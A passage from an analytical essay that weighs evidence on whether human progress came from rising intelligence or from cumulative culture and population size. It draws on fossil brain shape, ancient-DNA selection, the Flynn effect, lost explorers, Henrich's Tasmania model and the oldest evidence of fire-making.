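Neubauer had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that modern faces appeared long before the rounding began. But Zollikofer and colleagues found that over the past 160,000 years faces changed only moderately in shape and shrank a great deal. Their explanation depends on size, so Neubauer's argument probably doesn't refute it. Their own test also has a weakness, because it relies on three fossil children, too few to reveal anything but a large difference. And the adults from Herto and Qafzeh remained outside the modern range after a correction for the size of the face relative to the braincase. The prediction about children could have failed and didn't, which gives the explanation some support, but a few more skulls could overturn that result.

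### The sapient paradox

The British archaeologist Colin Renfrew asked why, if the genetic basis of humankind was in place so early, modern-looking societies took so long to appear. He called this delay the "sapient paradox". CARTA's *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, the abstract of one of his talks, puts the origin of our species at around 200,000 years ago and its spread from Africa at around 60,000. Villages, towns and cities began only with farming, within the last 11,000 years. Apart from the cave art of France and Spain, Renfrew thought the earlier signs of "mind" were meagre, including the beads and engraved ochre from Blombos in South Africa, which are about 70,000 years old.

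The first farms appeared nearly 290,000 years after the first full-sized brains, but about 24,000 years, or some 800 generations, after the latest date for the modern brain shape. A late change in the brain would therefore greatly shorten the delay between modern brains and farming, but would not remove it.

Farming is also hard to explain by a new kind of brain, because people took it up separately in the Near East, China and the Americas, all within several thousand years. The first Americans had crossed from Asia well before farming began, so a useful mutation in the Near East could not have reached the people who domesticated maize. It is much easier to believe that everyone already had the ability and something else changed than that similar mutations turned up in several places at nearly the same time. The end of the ice age, with the stable climate that followed, is an obvious candidate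 for what changed. Renfrew himself emphasized settled life, because people who stay in one place can store, own and measure things.

The delay is not a paradox if able brains are only one of several necessary conditions for progress, as in Mackie's account of causes. But it is also compatible with the view that brains had not yet finished evolving in some way that skulls can't show.

### A late mutation, or a slow assembly?

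The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change around 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. Fossils can't easily rule this out, because the brain's wiring can change without affecting the size or shape of the skull. Klein relied on artefacts instead. According to a passage on the late-change view reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, only remains from after 40,000 years ago "routinely imply" the ingenuity and social life of historical hunter-gatherers, and fully modern behaviour probably began in Africa about 50,000 years ago. On this view, claims of older art should rest on large numbers of patterned objects from sealed layers.

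If correct, Klein's proposal would strongly support the claim that intelligence is the source of progress. It would mean that people with large brains lived in much the same way for a couple of hundred thousand years, until an improvement in their brains led to painting, seafaring and eventually farming.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the sudden improvement never happened. In the African record, they found blades, bone tools, long-distance exchange, fishing and the use of pigment tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. These appear at sites far apart in space and time, but if a single mutation had made them all possible, one would expect them to appear together. The impression of a revolution came largely from Europe, where archaeologists had dug the most and where modern humans arrived from elsewhere already having many of these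 tools and practices.

More than two decades later, Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, found even this picture of gradual assembly too simple. They found a patchwork in which an innovation appears in one region, lasts for a while and disappears, while other regions have different innovations or none. In their view, this pattern doesn't support a single modern "package", a gradual development across the whole of Africa, or a direct link to changes in the brain. They explain it by proposing that people had similar abilities throughout but expressed them differently, depending largely on how many people there were and how well their groups were connected.

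The disappearances seem to me the most damaging to Klein's argument, because a useful gene that has spread through a population doesn't usually vanish when the population stops making beads.

Genetics adds another problem. Some southern African foragers descend from people who began to separate from everyone else's ancestors perhaps 200,000 years ago or more. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago could have spread to everyone only through later mixing. This is possible, but geneticists have not found a gene with such a history. The best-known candidate was a human variant of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, but Neanderthals had it too. According to Popular Archaeology's *Modern Human Brain Shape Evolved Gradually, Ushering in Modern Behavior*, Neubauer and colleagues also reject a single rapid event, although they think the brain was changing.

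We should expect a thin record even from people exactly like us, because most of what foragers make rots. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* examined nearly complete records of the belongings of three African forager groups and concluded that many fully modern populations would leave scant material evidence of their modernity. A defender of Klein can still reply that scattered early finds don't amount to a way of life, but a fully modern way of life could leave only scattered finds.

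The archaeologist John Shea, who makes stone tools himself, saw nothing primitive in 195,000-year-old stone tools from Ethiopia. According to *The Revolution That Wasn't* in The Wilson Quarterly, they were not very different from what a toolmaker could produce today. This suggests that human minds have changed little since then, but people with different minds can make similar tools. A better test would compare how hard tools were to make over a much longer period.

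### When stone tools became hard to make

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) compared stone tools by counting the steps needed to make each one. They call these steps procedural units, which Paige compares to the steps in a recipe. Scientific American reports that a 2.6-million-year-old sharp flake from Ethiopia took three steps, while a blade made in Finland around 10,000 years ago took 19.

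To estimate how complicated a tool could get without cumulative culture, they also looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, the efforts of inexperienced humans, and flakes struck at random, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). These took up to six steps to make. The table sets the results beside what was happening to the brains of hominins (members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees).

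| Years ago | Steps per tool | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | Close to that of apes at first, growing from about 2 million years ago |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Growing, mainly along with body size |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Growing by about 30%, without a matching growth in bodies |

The best match in the record between brains and technology comes around 600,000 years ago, when toolmaking moved well beyond what the baselines suggest people could manage alone and brain size began to increase faster than body size. The dates are far too rough to establish which came first.

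The count is limited too, because it covers only stone tools and misses skill that doesn't add a step, such as choosing a good piece of rock. Archaeologists also have more tools from recent periods, and a larger collection is more likely to include an unusually complicated one. But other evidence points to a similar date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first signs of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when toolmakers began fixing stone points to wooden handles. The adhesive alone is hard to get right, and watching probably wasn't enough to learn it. SciTechDaily cites hearths and hewn-log structures from the same broad period.

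Early hominins made stone tools for more than two million years without making them much more complicated. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in time between dated African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores of the early Stone Age. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins had ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. If parents passed that knowledge to their children throughout this period, their culture lasted without accumulating many improvements. But hominins could have left the same record by repeatedly reinventing simple flaking.

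Brain size is a poor guide to an individual species' tools. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, about the size of an ape's. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with sophisticated tools.

### Neanderthals and Denisovans

If cumulative culture is around 600,000 years old, it may be older than the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, and our species did not begin it. Whether Yudkowsky's premise about "human brains" holds then depends on whom we count as human. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, so at least one other large-brained hominin was alive for some 60% of his hundred thousand years. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, argue that brains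 expanded separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, so Neanderthals did not merely inherit their large brains from an ancestor they shared with us.

Neanderthals did much of what archaeologists once thought was unique to our species. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* lists mineral pigments, pierced beads, burials and regional styles of artefact among the finds researchers have linked to Neanderthals. They also made glue from birch bark, and a fragment of three-ply cord survives on a stone tool from the French site Abri du Maras.

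Researchers know much less about the Denisovans, an Asian group that geneticists identified in 2010 from a finger bone in Denisova Cave in Siberia. Stone tools from the cave's older layers are probably theirs. The upper layers contained bone points, pendants and a polished stone bracelet, but modern humans may have made some or all of these. It is hard to tell who made an object without the maker's bones beside it.

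Neanderthals and Denisovans both left us genes. People with ancestry from outside Africa inherited around 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some populations in Oceania have several per cent from Denisovans. Tibetans inherited a variant from Denisovans that helps them live at high altitude. It is harder to establish whether we also learned techniques from either group. In south-western France, archaeologists have found bone tools for smoothing hides that Neanderthals made about 50,000 years ago. Modern humans in Europe later used very similar ones, and leatherworkers still do. Modern humans may have copied the Neanderthals or invented the tool themselves, since a deer rib needs little shaping to become one. Excavators at Tinshemet Cave in Israel reported in 2025 that different hominin groups shared ways of making tools and burying their dead around 100,000 years ago. This suggests contact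 but doesn't show who taught whom.

Neanderthal brains may have lacked something ours had, but the fact that Neanderthals had big brains and never farmed is not evidence for it. They disappeared during the ice age, when modern humans had no farms either.

### Selection since farming began

Human evolution did not stop when farming started. Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to track how common gene variants were over thousands of years, and one recent result could be read as direct evidence that intelligence changed. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people, most of it new data, spanning 18,000 years. Migration, as well as natural selection, can change how common a variant is, so they tested whether when a person lived predicted their variants better than their relatedness to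 the rest of the sample did.

To study traits that many genes affect, geneticists used polygenic scores. They counted the copies a person has of each relevant variant, multiplied each count by the variant's association with the trait in people today, and added up the results. Over ten thousand years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 present-day standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12.

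The shift in the genes seems to be real. Migration within West Eurasia could create a false trend, but the schooling result held up when Akbari and colleagues used associations measured in East Asia, where migration patterns were unrelated. It also appeared, more weakly, in data comparing members of the same family. How the shift affected the people who carried these variants is less clear. There were no schools in the Neolithic, and a score for schooling reflects anything that helps people today stay in school, including health and patience. When the researchers split the score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, both had risen, and neither had risen significantly more than the other. The same variants also overlap heavily with those that reduce the risk of diabetes, so selection on how bodies handle food could have raised the scores as a side effect. Variants associated with brain volume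 showed no trend.

Even taken at face value, the shift is smaller than it sounds. Suppose the score correlates with test results at 0.3, which is in the range such scores reach among living Europeans. Test results have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predicted change is

0.74 × 0.3 × 15 ≈ 3.3 points

over ten thousand years. Variants that the score misses may have moved as well, so this is not a ceiling on the genetic change. It is only what the measured part would predict in a modern environment.

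The timing doesn't help explain modern progress either. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend fades towards zero, long before the steam engine. And farming may well have caused the selection, since it changed people's food, diseases and settlements. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also found a rise in a score for general cognition over the last 20,000 years, but no change in a set of variants linked to language. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) points out that most such research covers Europe. But people invented farming and writing in several other parts of the world.

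Human brains may even have shrunk. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that they did so about 3,000 years ago, possibly because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored by others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such drop. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last hundred years, leaving few from the millennia that mattered, and that the sample mixed populations from very different places. DeSilva's team maintains that brains have shrunk and that only the date and the reason are in doubt. A decline would weaken the case for tying progress to brain size but not refute it, because bodies also became smaller after the ice age and brain size only weakly predicts intelligence test scores among living people.

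### The rise in test scores

The largest recorded change in measured intelligence happened within living memory. Publishers of intelligence tests periodically adjust the scoring to keep the average at 100. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that each generation outscored the one before, so publishers had to keep making the tests harder. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013. Scores for abstract reasoning rose by about 4 points per decade, and scores for learned knowledge such as vocabulary rose by about 2.

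Genes cannot have changed enough in so short a time. The best evidence that the causes are environmental comes from Norway, where almost all young men used to take a test for military service. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers and found both the rise and the fall within families. If different families began having the most children, the national average would change, but younger brothers would not score differently from their older brothers.

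Researchers still disagree about which parts of the environment mattered. Better nutrition, fewer childhood infections, smaller families and less lead are all plausible. The evidence is strongest for schooling. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. Flynn stressed habits of thought. Someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have replied that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern test gives credit for saying that both are mammals, and schools and office work encourage that kind of answer.

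The rise in IQ scores is probably not entirely a rise in intelligence. At 2.8 points per decade, an average adult of 1910 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Yet people in 1910 ran railways and hospitals. They probably had much less practice with the abstract puzzles in the tests, and were not as far behind in everything else.

If any of the gain in ability is real, ability can change even when the brain does not. People with much the same genes became better at solving some kinds of new problem because of schools, medicine and food that earlier progress had made affordable. In that case, a good part of the influence ran from technology to ability, though a historian who found both rising together in the twentieth century could easily conclude that ability had caused the technology.

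## Can intelligent people invent without a large inherited culture?

Explorers have many times, without meaning to, tested Pinker's view that clever people can reason their way to a living in a strange place.

### Lost explorers

In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. According to the National Museum of Australia, his expedition was one of the most expensive in Australian history, with 27 camels. Burke, his surveyor William John Wills and two other men reached the Gulf of Carpentaria in February 1861. One died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek in April, about nine hours after the men waiting there had left.

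The three set off for South Australia, lost both their remaining camels and were stranded along the creek, in the country of the Yandruwandha people. Wills wrote in his journal that the Yandruwandha gave them fish and a bread called nardoo until they could eat no more. Nardoo is a small fern whose hard spore cases people grind into flour. Wills did not know it was a fern, and when he first went to gather some, he looked for a tree. A week later John King, the third man, noticed it growing on the ground, and Wills believed they could now support themselves for as long as they had to stay.

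The Yandruwandha moved camp, and by 20 June the explorers were living on nardoo alone. They ate four to five pounds of it a day between them but kept getting weaker. "I cannot understand this nardoo at all," Wills wrote. He and Burke had died by about the end of the month. King found the Yandruwandha, who took him in and fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, and a lack of that vitamin causes beriberi. The museum says the men ate the plant raw, but Wills mentions pounding and cleaning the seed and eating it as porridge, so their mistake was probably subtler. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says the mistake was not soaking the seed. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* adds that the local method removed only part of the danger, and that the Yandruwandha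 got vitamins from a varied diet. The Yandruwandha's way of living worked even though nobody on the creek in 1861 had heard of vitamins, and the explorers had copied only part of it.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call cases of explorers stranded without local knowledge the "lost European explorer experiment". Their main example is Sir John Franklin, who sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead poisoning. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and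 his crew survived.

These stories are weaker evidence than they look. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in one place, while the local Inuit lived in small groups, so even skilled hunters might have struggled. Burke and Wills were exhausted before they first ate nardoo. Successful improvisation also makes a duller story, so most of the famous cases are disasters. All of these men also had a very large inherited culture, but it suited other places. The cases do support the view that a year or two of hard thinking by able adults is a poor substitute for local knowledge. They don't show what a whole community could work out in a century.

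### Lost skills

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland went decades without reinventing important tools they had lost. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make them, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found a community with no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Arctic char filled the streams, but the Inughuit had no efficient way to catch them. They remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them. In about 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with all three tools, and the Inughuit adopted them immediately. Their new kayaks were broad, like those of Baffin Island, rather than sleek, like those of West Greenland, which is good evidence that the knowledge came from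 Baffin Island.

The date of the epidemic is doubtful. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, place the loss of kayaks and bows before 1818, when Europeans first met the Inughuit. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated kayak remains found nearby and concluded that local people used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. If the loss was earlier than Boyd and colleagues thought, the Inughuit went without these tools for more than 40 years, which makes their failure to reinvent them more striking.

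But LeMoine and Darwent attribute the changes to climate as well as disease. Driftwood may have been scarce during the colder centuries of the Little Ice Age, and people might have given up kayaks for lack of wood without forgetting how to make them. A wood shortage explains the missing bows less well, since other Inuit made bows partly from antler. The Inughuit were inventive with what they had. *Of Skin and Bones* describes a dogsled made of bones that a British expedition obtained from them in 1818.

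### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich explain such cases by arguing that innovation comes from a "collective brain", a population whose members learn from one another. As *Small steps for mankind* summarises this view, an inventor is someone in whom previously separate ideas meet. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a population innovates faster when more people are in contact, when they pass on skills more accurately and when they differ more in what they try.

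Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) illustrates the idea with two imaginary peoples. One in ten Geniuses works out a certain invention alone during a lifetime, but each Genius has only one friend to learn from. Only one in a thousand Butterflies works it out, but each has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. For the Geniuses, the share *s* who end up with the invention is

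*s* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *s*

which gives about 18%. For the Butterflies, the share is 99.9%. Henrich's point is that it is better to be sociable than smart if you want to have good technology.

His comparison changes two things at once, though, and the same arithmetic supplies the two combinations he leaves out.

| Share who have the invention | One friend | Ten friends |
|---|---|---|
| Geniuses | 18% | 99.9% |
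| Butterflies | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Being a Genius makes someone 90 times as likely to have the invention among people with one friend, but makes almost no difference among people with ten. However, the table covers only how widely an invention eventually spreads. A society of Geniuses with ten friends each would also come up with its next invention a hundred times as often, which would matter a great deal over a long history.

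### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already modelled mathematically when a population would keep a difficult skill and when it would lose it. Suppose *N* people practise a craft, such as making bone tools, and each has a skill level expressed as a number. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is hard, so the most likely result falls short of the original by an amount *a*. Attempts also vary, and *b* measures how widely. Occasionally, a lucky mistake or an experiment produces someone better than the person they copied.

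Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. If *m* is the most common level of skill, the chance that one learner falls below a level *x* is

exp(−exp(−(*x* − *m*)/*b*))

The chance that all *N* learners fall below *x* is this expression raised to the power *N*. This equals the same expression with *m* replaced by *m* + *b* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of *N* learners is therefore, on average, *b* ln *N* better than the average learner.

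The next generation copies that best person and loses something in doing so. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577*b* above its most common value, so the average copy is worse than the original by *a* − 0.577*b*. Subtracting this loss from the best person's lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change = *b* ln *N* − (*a* − 0.577*b*) = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

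The population keeps or improves the skill only if this is above zero, which requires

*N* > exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

The population needs about 616 learners for a skill with *a*/*b* = 7, but only about 19 for an easier skill with *a*/*b* = 3.5. The next table gives the change in each generation for both skills, in units of *b*.

| Learners | Hard skill (*a*/*b* = 7) | Easier skill (*a*/*b* = 3.5) |
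|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | −1.8 | +1.7 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| 10,000 | +2.8 | +6.3 |

In the model, a community with a hundred learners gets steadily better at the easier craft but forgets the hard one, even though nobody becomes less intelligent. A brilliant toolmaker may still appear occasionally, but too few people are learning for anyone to match her, so her improvement is lost when she dies or soon after. People can therefore reinvent a lost skill repeatedly without ever recovering it permanently.

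The equation implies that intelligence matters a great deal and population size much less, although it is sometimes read the other way. Population enters only through its logarithm, so multiplying it by ten adds only 2.3*b* to the change in each generation. Halving *a* from 7*b* to 3.5*b* adds 3.5*b*, as much as multiplying the population by 33. Better memory, closer attention and clearer language could all reduce *a*, and a talent for trying different things could raise *b*, which also helps. If learners were good enough to bring *a*/*b* below 0.577, the required population would fall below one, and a lone thinker could keep improving the craft indefinitely.

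Henrich thinks this last possibility is rare, because people soon make the improvements that an ordinary person can reason out, and those that remain are hard to see. That is plausible for bows and canoes, but he did not measure it. Both *a* and *b* depend on the craft as well as the mind, since a throwing club is easier to copy than a fishing net. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate them by experiment.

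He also assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. That is reasonable for comparing human societies, but it means that differences in ability can't explain any of the differences the model produces. The model gives no reason to think that a species would gain little from better memory or reasoning.

### Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was still joined to Australia. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. The Australian archaeologist Rhys Jones described Tasmania's history as a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this and argues that the Tasmanians were as able as anyone, but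 that isolation left them with too few people to learn from.

The best evidence of an actual loss is bone tools. At Rocky Cape there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Some were probably used to make warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also lacked. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer. This fits the model, which predicts that a smaller population will lose difficult skills and keep improving easy ones.

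Jones also found that the Tasmanians had stopped eating fish by about 3,800 years ago. Critics have suggested that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that it is equally puzzling for a coastal people in a cool climate never to have taken up fishing, but his account of how skills decay doesn't explain why people would fail to acquire one. He also acknowledges that many other items on his list are things the Tasmanians lost "or never developed". If mainlanders invented some of these after the seas rose, the Tasmanians could not have forgotten them.

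To estimate *N*, Henrich starts from Jones's figure of about 4,000 people living in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Half would have been of the relevant sex for any given craft, and leaving out children and the old reduces *N* to between 800 and 1,000. Suppose *N* had earlier been 4,000, as in one of his illustrations. By his formula, 4,000 learners can keep any skill with *a*/*b* up to about 8.9, while 1,000 can keep those up to about 7.5. Isolation would therefore have made the Tasmanians lose only the skills between these two values, since they could still keep easier ones and would already have lost harder ones. If they had once belonged to a much larger mainland network of 100,000 learners, the upper value would be about 12. Without measurements of *a* and *b*, we can't tell whether bone tools fall within the range.

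In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the model's assumptions about imitation did not fit the evidence from Tasmania and that the islanders' toolkit was adequate for their way of life. He compared hunter-gatherer groups and found that the complexity of their tools varied with their environment, not their population size. Where the growing season is short, people depend more on animals that are hard to catch, and a failed hunt can mean starvation, so elaborate equipment is worth making. Tasmania is mild and rich in shellfish and seals. The Tasmanians also lived there in isolation for ten thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with a disastrous loss of skill.

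Henrich's best evidence against an environmental explanation comes from Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. It is colder than Tasmania but similarly windy and maritime, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. Yet they had bows, nets, bird snares, barbed harpoons and sewn canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. This makes it harder to believe that such tools would have been useless in a place like Tasmania. The Fuegians were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. But Tierra del Fuego is also harsher, as Read's explanation requires, so the comparison does not distinguish the two explanations as clearly as Henrich suggests.

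### Counting tools and people

Tasmania alone can't settle the matter, because it differed from its neighbours in several ways at once. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups before industrial technology arrived. The islanders all got food from the same sort of sea, so differences in environment should matter less. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, Tonga had 17,500 people and 55 kinds, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds.

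The correlation between the number of tools and the logarithm of population is about 0.86, but it falls to about 0.68 without Hawaii. There are also exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had more people than Yap but fewer than half as many tools. Kline and Boyd also rated how much contact each society had with others. Chuuk, with 9,200 people and a lot of contact, had 40 kinds of tool, while Manus, with 13,000 people and little contact, had 28. This is consistent with neighbours being part of the collective brain, though ten cases are too few to be confident.

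Islanders sometimes lost technologies they needed. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people on the Torres Islands in Melanesia, who must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, had only bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing. People on the nearby Banks Islands had gone without canoes for a time and were slowly relearning how to build them. Rivers found no shortage of wood. His cases lack detail, as Henrich admits, but they make the Tasmanian case look less exceptional. The Banks Islanders' partial recovery also shows that people can regain a lost skill.

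Outside Oceania, the results depend on how people got their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had larger toolkits. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link, even though the hypothesis is meant to explain a time when everyone was a hunter-gatherer.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues emphasized this point in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They also argued that the models misrepresent how people learn, because children in small-scale societies learn most crafts from their parents and other relatives rather than by copying the best toolmaker in the whole population. Henrich had tried to address this problem in 2004. The field studies he cited disagree widely. Some credit parents with 70 to 80% of the transmission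 of craft skills, while others find that parents explain only about 5% of the variation in how adults behave. He calculated that if people sometimes copied the best person and otherwise copied their parents, skill would change more slowly but the required population would stay the same.

That calculation works only if children copy their parents without loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, the loss stays the same while the benefit of a large population shrinks. If half of all learning is from parents and everything else is unchanged, the population required for the hard skill rises from 616 to about 380,000. The true figure would be lower, because skills that run in families would widen the differences between people and give learners better models to choose from. It would be lower still if people learned a craft at home and later improved by watching an expert, which seems realistic.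 But the result is much more sensitive to who teaches whom than Henrich's paper suggests.

In *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016), Henrich and colleagues replied that the effect appears in models with various assumptions about learning. They added that the relevant population is the number of people who share information, not the number a census would count, and accused Vaesen's team of ignoring studies that link population size to innovation and to the complexity of languages. The point about censuses is fair, since a forager in a small band may meet many hundreds of people in a lifetime. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if a small group has complicated tools, a defender can always suppose that it had more contact with its neighbours than anyone recorded. Kline and Boyd avoided this problem by rating contact separately, and other studies would need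 to do the same.

The evidence from outside technology is also mixed. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, neither music nor language clearly changes faster in larger populations. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less in the models if complexity is defined, as the economist Herbert Simon defined it, by how the parts of a thing depend on one another. A thicker limb, for instance, may improve a bow only if the string and arrows change as well. They point out that nobody yet has the evidence to say which definition suits real tools.

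### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary group size while keeping everything else the same. In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had men play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. In each round, players chose one item to make and received a score for it. They could then see one another's scores and look at how another player had made his item. Larger groups lost less of what the demonstrations had taught them and improved on it more often. They were also more likely to still be making both items at the end.

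In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how the number of people someone can learn from affects skill. In one experiment, ten "generations" of five untrained people tried to recreate a picture in an image-editing program and left instructions for the next generation. In one condition, each learner saw the work of a single predecessor, and in the other, the work of all five. Learners with one predecessor made no progress over the generations. Those with five kept improving, and by the end the worst of them was better than the best of the other group. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult climbing knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster among learners with one predecessor. Both conditions had five people per generation, so the results reflect how many people each learner could learn from, not population size.

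Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They asked people to build paper planes over several generations and measured how far the planes flew, and the smaller populations improved the most. Henrich's model can explain why group size makes little difference on some tasks, since an easy skill needs hardly anyone to sustain it, but it can't explain why extra people would do harm. Perhaps having many examples makes it harder to copy any of them well. In that case *a* would rise with *N*, but the model treats the two as independent.

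It is doubtful how far these experiments represent real societies. A laboratory generation lasts minutes or hours, and the learners don't depend on the result for food or have relatives who can help them over several years. The experimenters also choose how hard the task is. In Henrich's formula, increasing a group from 2 people to 16 prevents the loss of a skill only if *a*/*b* is between about 1.3 and 3.3. Group size will have a strong effect on tasks in that range, and a weaker effect or none on tasks outside it. The experiments are good evidence that people can lose skills when they have too few others to learn from, but they don't show whether this happened in Tasmania. They also weren't designed to vary the players' ability, so they don't show how many ordinary people it would take to match a few exceptional ones.

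More contact isn't always better either. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size in which players could learn either from everyone or from only some of the others. The fully connected players quickly copied whoever was ahead and ended up doing much the same thing. The partially connected players tried more varied approaches and combined them into complex solutions that no fully connected group found. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* presents a related theoretical result, that a population can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from one person. Copying the best person drives all the improvement in Henrich's model, but it can also reduce the variety that later improvements need.

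## How much was invented without understanding?

In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky described the intelligence that "cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire" as a power to "search paths through the great web of causality". If he is right, the people behind these four achievements should have understood some of the causes and effects involved.

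But if Boyd, Richerson and Henrich are right, a technique can also improve without anyone understanding it. People or accidents have to keep producing variants, the better variants have to outlast the worse ones, and somebody has to copy the better ones. For each of the four examples, we can ask who varied the method, who or what picked the better version, and who had causal understanding, which means knowing why a method works and not just that it does.

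### Fire

Hominins used fire long before the earliest evidence that they could make it. Sites in Africa suggest that they were using natural fires over a million years ago, according to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025). Someone who carries home a burning branch has to learn what feeds a fire and what puts it out, but not how to start one.

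The oldest evidence of fire-making comes from Barnham in Suffolk, England, and is more than 400,000 years old. A team led by Nick Ashton and Rob Davis of the British Museum found a patch of heated clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat, and two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint. The previous record, from northern France, was about 50,000 years old. The pyrite is important evidence because somebody probably brought it to the site. Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, quotes Ashton as saying that the team had never found any before in more than 36 years of fieldwork in the area. Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* adds that the fire-makers, probably early Neanderthals, lit fires there several times.

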